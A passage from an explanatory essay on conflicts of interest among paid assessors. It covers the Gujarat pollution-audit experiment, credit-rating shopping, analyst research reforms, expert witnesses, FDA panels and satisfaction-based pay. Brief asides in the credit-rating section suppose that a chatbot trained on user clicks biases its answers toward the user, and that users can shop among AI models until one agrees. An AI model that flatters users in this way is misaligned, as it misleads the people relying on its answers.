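Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because plants often paid less than a proper audit cost. For a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or about 800 dollars, including laboratory tests. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 on average, and people in the industry said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. In a longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo and colleagues add that several auditors with the best reputations had cut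 back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. Opinion shopping had both tempted honest auditors and driven some of them out of the market.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. By random draw, the researchers placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

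- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
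- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, scaling it by how much that pollutant normally varied, and averaging the results. The average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonus changed how much each auditor earned without increasing the total.

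Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 93% of the plants within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors apparently chose figures that would pass without looking too good.

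Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued under the reform. For suspended particles, auditors still reported 39% of readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the back-checks.

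The evidence suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, 9 in 2009 and 15 in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, and how honestly they reported it depended on the terms of the job.

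### Truthful reports and cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations and did badly on other pollutants too. The reform did not clearly increase the share of readings within the legal limit, which rose by less than 3 percentage points.

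The improvement was concentrated among the worst polluters because they had the most to fear from the regulator once audits became believable. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power or water less than 10% of the time when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when it was over ten times the limit.

Truthful audits would presumably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them. Manufacturers had sued to end the old scheme, complaining that the regulator never used the reports. In 2010, the Gujarat High Court kept the audits in place and ordered the regulator to follow up on them (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016).

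A parallel experiment tested more frequent government inspections. In preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues report that annual inspections per plant rose from 1.4 to 3.1 and the regulator issued more citations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations. The estimates for honest audits and extra inspections are both too imprecise to show which works better.

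### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from removing the plant's control over its auditor. The same plants received random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks at once, and the bonus followed a year later. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The parts probably depended on one another. If the researchers had fixed the fee but let plants choose their auditors, plants could still have picked lenient ones. If they had assigned auditors at random without fixing the fee, auditors could have overcharged or demanded money for a good report. Assigned auditors on fixed fees could still have taken bribes, or skipped the laboratory tests to save money, if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks alone would have made lying riskier, but lenient auditors would still have attracted more clients.

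Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during 2009, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus had its own effect. That seems likely, but they also applied the scoring formula to each auditor's 2009 readings to show how it worked, so some auditors may have reacted to seeing a score as much as to the money.

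Back-checks may also have had an effect on their own. Late in 2010, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system, perhaps because they realized they could now be checked there. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

The bonus avoids the problem in Prendergast's theory of yes men, where a boss pays a worker for agreeing with her own hunch, so the worker tries to guess it. The bonus instead rewarded auditors for matching a measurement taken later by people with no stake in the plant. An auditor who wanted to match it had few better options than measuring carefully and reporting the result.

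Pollution suits this method because a technician can return within days and measure much the same thing. Many of the judgments in a company's accounts, such as whether a customer will eventually pay, can't be checked in ten days. Duflo and colleagues also note that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so assignments of more than a year may suit them better. If a regulator copied the Gujarat design too closely, auditors could lose much of the client knowledge that opponents of rotation want to preserve.

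The reform also did not stop plants from skipping audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in the reformed group filed no report. The rate was similar in the other group, so the reform probably did not cause plants to skip audits, but the dirtiest plants seem to have been among the most likely to do so.

### After the experiment

The leaders of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board approved a permanent version in 2012, with random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by expert academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019). The board introduced the changes in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. Both organizations have an interest in showing that the work had influence, because 3ie helped fund the research and the experimenters belong to J-PAL's research network.

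The changes that 3ie lists for the permanent scheme do not include the experiment's bonus for accuracy, although the jump in reported pollution in 2010 suggests that the bonus mattered. It is also unclear how consistently the board has carried out the re-checks. The 80% reduction in false reports came from a two-year trial with all the parts in place, and there is no strong reason to assume that the permanent scheme matches it.

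3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* credits the findings with informing national discussions and discussions among other state pollution boards, which is well short of adopting the reform. Duflo and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, but most of those benefits go to people who live near the plants and don't pay for audits. They also warned that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

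## Did credit ratings improve when someone other than the issuer paid?

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA for the safest to D for one that has stopped paying. Until about 1970, investors paid the rating agencies. The agencies then began charging the issuers, the companies and other borrowers that sell the bonds. In the Gujarat experiment, plants no longer controlled either the choice or the payment of their auditors, so it is hard to isolate the effect of payment. Bond ratings are better evidence of that effect, because one large agency began charging issuers four years after its main rival did.

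### Why investors stopped paying

Bond ratings began in 1909, when John Moody published a book of letter grades for most listed railroad bonds. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, find that when a grade was lower than the market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on the bond, even though Moody's grades largely reflected public information.

A published rating is hard to sell to investors because they can easily share it. Suppose studying a bond costs an agency $50,000 and 100 investors would each gain $1,000 from the rating. Together they would gain $100,000, twice what the study costs. But if 30 investors subscribe and the other 70 free-ride by getting the rating from a friend, the agency collects at most $30,000 and loses money. An issuer can't free-ride this way because it needs a rating for its own bond, and if the rating is good, it wants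 everyone to see it.

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. The economist Lawrence White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, suggests several possible reasons for the change. The agencies may have feared that photocopiers would ruin sales of their rating manuals. The railroad Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, which frightened investors and gave issuers more reason to seek a reassuring grade. Regulators had also barred banks since the 1930s from buying bonds that the manuals classed as speculative, which left many issuers with little choice but to get a rating. Nobody has established which reason mattered most.

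Free riding also helps explain why investor-paid agencies have stayed small. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, the investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but doesn't take over the market, partly because some investors free-ride and partly because issuers and their agencies adapt to it. Bongaerts concludes that investor-paid ratings leave society worse off, since two agencies spend money studying the same bond.

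### What changed at Standard and Poor's

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Until July 1974, only Moody's charged issuers, and its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

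Using Moody's as the benchmark rules out many other explanations. A stronger economy, for example, should have raised grades at both agencies. S&P's grades rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had simply adopted a more lenient method, grades should have risen more widely.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings reduced a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The effect on each bond was modest, but investors were accepting a lower return on bonds that were no safer than before.

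S&P's higher grades weren't necessarily less accurate, since its grades before 1974 might have been too strict. The comparison with Moody's can't settle this because it doesn't check the grades against later defaults. But if S&P was correcting its own strictness, it had no obvious reason to do so only where the issuer's payments or incentives were greatest.

### Raters paid by investors

A few agencies still sell ratings to investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, whose subscribers pay for its ratings. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk, even after adjusting for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also had higher accuracy ratios. The ratio is 1 if every company that later defaults was rated below every company that doesn't, and 0 if the ratings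 are no better than chance.

These two agencies differ in more than who pays them. Rapid Ratings calculates its grades from financial statements with a formula, while Moody's analysts also meet the company's managers and use their own judgment. Grades from a formula are quick to update and hard for managers to influence by making a good impression, whoever pays for them.

*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found less favorable results for a different investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, when comparing it with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several steps at once. Investor payment therefore seems to be more reliably associated with faster ratings than with more accurate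 ones. That makes some sense, since investors trade on news and issuers prefer to avoid bad news.

Investors also have a preferred rating for a bond, high if they already own it and low if they hope to buy it cheaply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which the paying client's position biased the ratings that participants gave. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. It is still relevant to a chatbot trained on user clicks, because participants biased the ratings even though the client who paid for them was also relying on them.

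Investor-paid agencies may do more good by putting pressure on issuer-paid ones. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones started to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover and when, so whatever led it to cover a firm may also have led S&P to examine that firm more closely. But Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry and credit rating*, report a similar pattern in China. China Bond Rating, which is partly a public utility and partly investor-paid, entered the market in 2010, and the existing issuer-paid agencies then inflated their ratings less.

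Competition from another issuer-paid agency, by contrast, seems to make ratings less accurate. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. Issuers could take their business to Fitch, while Egan-Jones, which investors paid, helped investors notice when S&P's ratings were too generous.

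### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently grade the same bond. Each is correct half the time, one notch too high a quarter of the time, and one notch too low a quarter of the time. (A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) Each agency's errors average out to zero, but the issuer sees all three grades in private and publishes only the highest.

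The published grade is too high whenever at least one agency errs upward. The chance that none does is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so the published grade is too high 58% of the time. It is too low only if all three err downward, which happens less than 2% of the time.

| Agencies consulted | Published grade too high | Published grade too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
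| 2 | 44% | 6% | 0.38 notches too high |
| 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.56 notches too high |
| 5 | 76% | 0.1% | 0.76 notches too high |

An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract 0.56 notches from the published grade. The corrected grade would be more reliable than one agency's unselected grade, with an error variance of 0.28 instead of 0.5, but less reliable than the average of all three grades, which would have an error variance of 0.17. However, the investor usually can't tell whether a published grade is the only one the issuer sought or the highest of five.

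Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) develop this idea in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. Honest agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. They disagree more about complex bonds, such as those backed by thousands of mortgages. In the example, doubling the size of each error also doubles the average inflation, to 1.1 notches with three agencies. The theory could therefore explain why ratings became inflated as bonds grew more complex before the 2008 financial crisis, even if no agency became less honest. It assumes that investors don't fully allow for the issuer's choice of rating. More competition among agencies increases the inflation because the issuer has more ratings to choose from, much as a user can move between AI models until one agrees.

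Shopping also gives agencies a reason to inflate their grades. In the example, if all three agencies are honest and the issuer breaks ties at random, each has a one-in-three chance of having its grade published. If one agency adds a notch to every grade while the others stay honest, its chance rises to 70%. This would more than double its expected income if it earns its fee only when the issuer publishes its grade.

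In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model a rating agency that weighs the extra income from inflating a rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond later fails. Inflating is most tempting when many investors take ratings on trust and few bonds are failing, so the model predicts that ratings will be most inflated in a boom. In the model, two competing agencies can also serve investors worse than a monopoly, because issuers can shop between them for the higher rating.

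They propose that issuers pay the fee before they see the grade, and that agencies publish every grade they produce. Publishing every grade would solve the shopping problem in the example, since investors could average all three. But an agency paid in advance might still grade generously in the hope of rating the issuer's next bond. To remove that temptation, someone other than the issuer would have to choose the agency.

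### The plan to assign raters

In May 2010, the United States Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to change how rating agencies were chosen for structured finance, meaning bonds backed by pools of loans or other assets. A new board, with a majority of investor representatives, would have chosen the agency for each bond's initial rating. The issuer would still have paid, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies it liked, but it could no longer have hidden an unfavourable initial rating.

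The plan was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. Section 939F of the Dodd–Frank Act, the financial reform law passed that July, instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea. After the study, the SEC was to set up an assignment system as it judged "necessary or appropriate", which gave it wide discretion not to act.

The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) was a staff study on which the Commission itself expressed no view. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered whether the SEC should create an assignment system, find another way of paying agencies, or modify an existing programme under its Rule 17g-5. That programme lets agencies the issuer hasn't hired see the same information as the agency it has hired, so that they can publish competing ratings. The study recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held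 in May 2013.

No assignment system followed. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) reports that two SEC advisory committees were reviewing the issuer-pays model again just before the pandemic, but their review does not appear to have led to a rule either. American issuers still generally choose and pay their rating agencies.

Franken's plan faced two reasonable objections. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well, and investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The board could have answered the first objection by giving more work to accurate agencies. But bonds can take years to default, so an agency might have collected fees for most of a decade before anyone could show that its ratings were poor. The researchers in Gujarat, by contrast, could check an auditor's reading within days.

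The European Union requires issuers to rotate rating agencies, but only in a small part of the market. Some evidence supported a wider rule. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but not lower default rates. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest. The European Commission proposed rotation for issuer-paid ratings in general, but the regulation that passed in 2013 covers only re-securitisations, which are bonds backed by other asset-backed bonds. An issuer of these must normally change agencies after four years. Few such bonds were still being issued after the 2008 crisis, so the rule is unlikely to reveal much about whether rotation works.

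Chinese rating agencies have begun piloting a return to the investor-pays model after several top-rated companies defaulted, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025). Summaries will stay free, but investors will probably have to pay for the full analysis. This may reduce free riding, since a long report is harder to share than a grade, but it will work only if investors want more than the grade.

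### Making banks pay for independent stock research

American regulators did carry out a similar reform for stock research. Analysts at investment banks advise investors on which shares to buy, while their colleagues earn fees by helping the companies that issue those shares raise money. Regulators alleged that the bankers influenced analysts' pay and pressed analysts to recommend clients' shares. At one point in 2000, analysts at banks and brokers had 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.

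In April 2003 ten banks settled the case for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the allegations, and two more joined the next year. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) sets out the terms. The banks had to physically separate analysts from bankers, and could no longer base analysts' pay on investment-banking revenue or bankers' opinions. The original ten also had to spend $432.5 million on research by outside firms and offer it to their customers for five years. Each bank had to hire at least three such firms, but an independent consultant had the final say over what to buy, so the banks paid for the research without controlling who wrote it.

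*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) studied the effects of the settlement and the related rules by comparing recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. Before the reforms, affiliated analysts, whose employers had recently helped sell a company's securities, were more likely than others to recommend buying its shares. This difference disappeared after the reforms, but affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

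Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. A likely reason is that investors had already learned how to interpret the old ones. A "hold" is a serious warning when analysts recommend buying almost everything, but it may mean only that the shares are unexciting once analysts use it freely.

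Many brokers also replaced a five-step scale, which typically ran from "strong buy" to "strong sell", with a three-step one. The economist René Stulz and colleagues report that the share of recommendations on five-step scales fell from 85% to below 20%. A shorter scale makes it harder to flatter a client with a "strong buy", but also harder to rate one good company above another.

Five of the six studies in the GAO review that examined optimism also found that it fell, with fewer positive recommendations, more negative ones, or both. The reforms may not fully explain the drop, because the ratio of buy to sell recommendations had been falling since mid-2000, as share prices collapsed. There is less evidence that recommendations became more useful. Three of four studies found that investors learned the same amount or less from changes in recommendations after the reforms. One institutional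 money manager told the GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

The independent research did not last much beyond the payments. IR Impact's *Independent research grows under the global settlement* (2009) reports that the five-year programme cost the twelve banks a total of $460 million and ended on 31 July 2009. The money had helped several independent firms start or expand, according to Marketplace's *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer* (2009), though there were doubts about how many individual investors used their reports. Once the requirement lapsed, independent firms lost revenue. *Independent Analyst Research Fades*, by the law firm Cooley, cites a forecast that spending on such research would fall 24% below its 2008 level. Investors were evidently not willing to pay as much for independent research as regulators had required the banks to pay.

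The rules separating analysts from bankers lasted longer. On 5 December 2025, the SEC consented to ending what remained of the settlement (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A court approved the change in the Merrill Lynch case on 16 December, according to a case database at NYU Law. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda blamed regulation for a decline in research on smaller companies. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the requirement that a chaperone oversee all communication between analysts and bankers.

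Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, replied to Levitt in *Time to Move On*. He points out that FINRA's Rule 2241 already bars bankers from influencing analysts' pay and covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never reached. Cook is defending his own organization's rule, but he seems to be right that the ban on bankers setting analysts' pay remains, even though the chaperones have gone. Neither the settlement nor Rule 2241 stops a bank from paying analysts out of its overall profits, which still depend partly on the companies they write about.

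## Are experts more candid when the people they serve do not pay or rate them?

In American court cases, each side usually hires and pays its own experts. Federal judges and lawyers surveyed about expert testimony both said the most frequent problem was experts who became advocates for the side that hired them, according to *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*. Patients and students may not pay their doctors and teachers directly, but they often fill in surveys that can affect pay and promotion. Having someone else pay the expert therefore doesn't help much if the client's rating still decides how well the expert does.

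### Experts hired by one side

Even if being hired doesn't change an expert's opinion, testimony can be biased because a lawyer can talk to three psychologists and hire the one who already agrees. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out this explanation with an experiment. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests for assessing offenders, in return for some paid consulting a few weeks later, which was actually the experiment. All 108 experts who came back scored the same sex offenders from the same files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

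According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with the experts, claiming to represent one side or the other, and then left them to work for $100 a file. Only four of them guessed that the case was fake.

One of the tests was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits scored from 0 to 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Since 30 is the usual threshold for concern, a six-point difference could affect whether someone stays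 locked up.

The largest gap between prosecution and defence experts' scores in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, a more standardized measure of the risk of reoffending that probably leaves less room for judgment.

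Not every expert showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But those who did were unlikely to notice. When the researchers later sent the experts their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be the biased ones, and older and younger experts blamed each other. Telling experts to be objective is unlikely to help much if they already think they are.

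The experiment is strong evidence that working for one side changes experts' judgments, but weaker evidence that money does. Both groups earned the same fee for the same work. The difference in their judgments could have come from loyalty to the team, the lawyer's short talk, or hope of more work. No group worked for a neutral court, so the experiment can't show how much bias a neutral appointment would remove.

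### Experts appointed by a court

Otzipka and Volbert (2026) included a neutral group in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. They randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, which represents an alleged victim who joins the case against the defendant.

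The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the child's statement, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the accessory prosecution. Half the participants used a structured method, listing the possible explanations and marking how well each piece of evidence fitted each one. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they emphasized.

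This is weak evidence that hiring does not affect experts' conclusions. More than half the participants were students, and nobody's career depended on pleasing a lawyer. The study also had fewer than the 206 people the researchers originally wanted, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It does suggest that bias can enter through the choice of evidence even when the final ratings look the same, so a judge who compared only the experts' conclusions would miss it.

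American federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but they do it so rarely that the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, studied why. The economist J. Gregory Sidak, whom Judge Richard Posner appointed to advise on damages in one case, also describes the practice as rarely used in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013). One likely reason is that American trials depend on each side presenting its own evidence and attacking the other's. Another possible reason is that a jury might trust the judge's expert so completely that an honest mistake would decide the case.

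A court appointment doesn't remove experts' existing opinions. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death-penalty cases. 140 would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Another 18 would refuse only the prosecution or work only for the defence, while nobody would refuse only the defence. The 42 who refused everyone were more opposed to the death penalty, on average, than the 140 who accepted everyone. A judge choosing at random from willing experts would therefore draw on a group slightly more favourable to executions than the psychologists as a whole. The survey shows an association between attitudes and stated choices, but it didn't examine actual cases.

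Public employment doesn't necessarily make experts neutral either. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a study of 109 evaluators in cases about sexually violent predators. Those employed by state agencies tended to report risk the way prosecution experts did, not the way defence experts did. The study can't show why, but the state is usually the party trying to keep the offender confined in these cases.

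Another remedy is for an intermediary to choose the expert and pass on the files without revealing which side wanted the opinion. Murrie and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, because their experts differed only after learning whom they were supposedly working for. But unless the court made it disclose every opinion, a side could still commission five blind ones and show the jury only the most favorable, much as a bond issuer can with ratings.

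### Ties to one company or several

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions. It often picks academic physicians, on the theory that they will be unbiased, according to The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The company seeking approval, known as the sponsor, doesn't hire the committee, but it may have paid some members for work such as consulting or giving talks, and some may own its shares.

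Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings between 1997 and 2011. Two earlier studies had found no significant link between members' finances and their votes. With much more data, Pham-Kanter found a significant link among members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor.

She reports the results as odds ratios, which compare a member's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of a member who has no ties. The odds are the chance of voting for the sponsor divided by the chance of voting against it. The last column below shows what her estimates would mean if a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, a figure chosen only for illustration.

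| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor only, through a seat on its advisory board | 4.97 | 88% |

The estimate for members with ties to several companies was too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. This may be because someone with several paying clients can risk annoying one of them. A favourable vote might also please one client at the expense of another. Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

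Both estimates are imprecise, and the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that conflicts become harmless when an expert has enough of them. The advisory-board result is more striking, but companies did not choose board members at random. They have good reason to invite doctors who already like their drugs, and such doctors might vote for the drugs even without being paid.

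Later work makes the picture less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than their finances did. A ban on company money would also not address what the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* calls intellectual bias, in which a member is already firmly convinced of the answer.

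### Who appoints the panel

The FDA chooses the members of its drug advisory panels and does not have to follow their advice. By law, the panels include a consumer representative alongside the scientists, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. These representatives seldom receive money from drug companies themselves, but the charities and campaign groups they help run often do.

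*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings of drug-review panels between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received drug-company money that year. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. A sponsor can therefore have a financial tie to a panel member without paying that member directly. The study did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote, but at least 60% of panel votes are not unanimous, so one or two members can affect the outcome.

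Whoever appoints a panel can also influence its advice without paying anyone. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccine schedules and began replacing them. He said the old committee had too many conflicts of interest, wanted it to be independent of vaccine makers, and argued that a fresh start would restore public trust. Medical organizations and former members replied that the committee already had rules on disclosing conflicts and abstaining from votes. They wanted it to be independent of the health secretary, and said he was replacing experienced specialists with people closer to his own views.

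That committee's advice isn't binding either, since health officials decide whether to adopt it. But it has more practical force than an FDA panel's vote, because once officials accept a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine.

### Rewarding doctors for satisfied patients

Health insurers use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and help set their bonuses, which gives doctors a reason to agree when a patient asks for an unnecessary scan or prescription. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults to examine whether satisfied patients end up with better care. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for health, age, income, insurance and earlier use of medical care.

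The most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care the following year and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They were less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to a hospital. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of about four years.

None of this was randomized. The researchers suggest that satisfied patients may receive more treatment of little benefit and sometimes suffer harm from it. But seriously ill people may also depend more on their doctors, appreciate them more and die sooner. When the researchers left out the patients in the worst health, the gap in mortality grew to 44%. That is evidence against the simplest version of this second explanation, but does not rule it out. For example, their list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer,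 although other measures of health may have picked up some of its effects.

Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, suggested several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious. In the original study's unadjusted figures, the most satisfied patients spent less than 2% more than the least satisfied, so the 8.8% figure depends heavily on the adjustments. Mortality also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle quarters had risks only 8% and 2% above the least satisfied quarter, and neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

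More importantly, the study didn't look at how the patients' doctors were paid. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research which found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for recent low back pain, though this too is a correlation. A randomized trial found that patients' requests strongly influenced whether doctors prescribed antidepressants. So there is experimental evidence that doctors give in to requests, but only correlational evidence that tying their pay to ratings makes them do it more.

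Doctors can sometimes refuse a request without losing the patient's goodwill. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which patients stayed satisfied when the doctor took their concerns seriously and explained the decision. But this takes longer than writing a prescription, and a doctor with a full waiting room may not have the time.

In the best-known attempt to weaken such an incentive, Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, stopped using patients' ratings of pain control to set hospital payments, starting with the 2018 fiscal year. Since October 2012, it has based part of its payments to hospitals on their performance, including their scores in patient surveys. Medicare removed the pain questions from the payment formula because many doctors complained that they encouraged opioid prescribing, though it said it knew of no studies linking the two.

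The direct incentive had been very small. In the last year that the questions counted, 2% of a hospital's basic payments depended on its overall performance. Patient surveys made up a quarter of the performance score, and pain was one of eight survey measures, so about 0.06% of the payments depended on the pain questions. Managers may have put pressure on doctors out of proportion to this amount. But opioid prescribing had already been falling for several years, and states and insurers were restricting it at the same time, so a further fall after the questions stopped counting would not show that they had increased prescribing.

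### Students who rate their teachers

Better evidence on what ratings measure comes from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 of these students. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams. The professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient marker could do little to help his own students.

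The researchers measured each calculus professor by how well the professor's students did in the calculus course and by how well the same students later did in courses that required calculus, such as aeronautics. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised students' results on that measure by about 0.05 standard deviations, a small but detectable amount. But professors who did well on one measure generally did not do well on the other.

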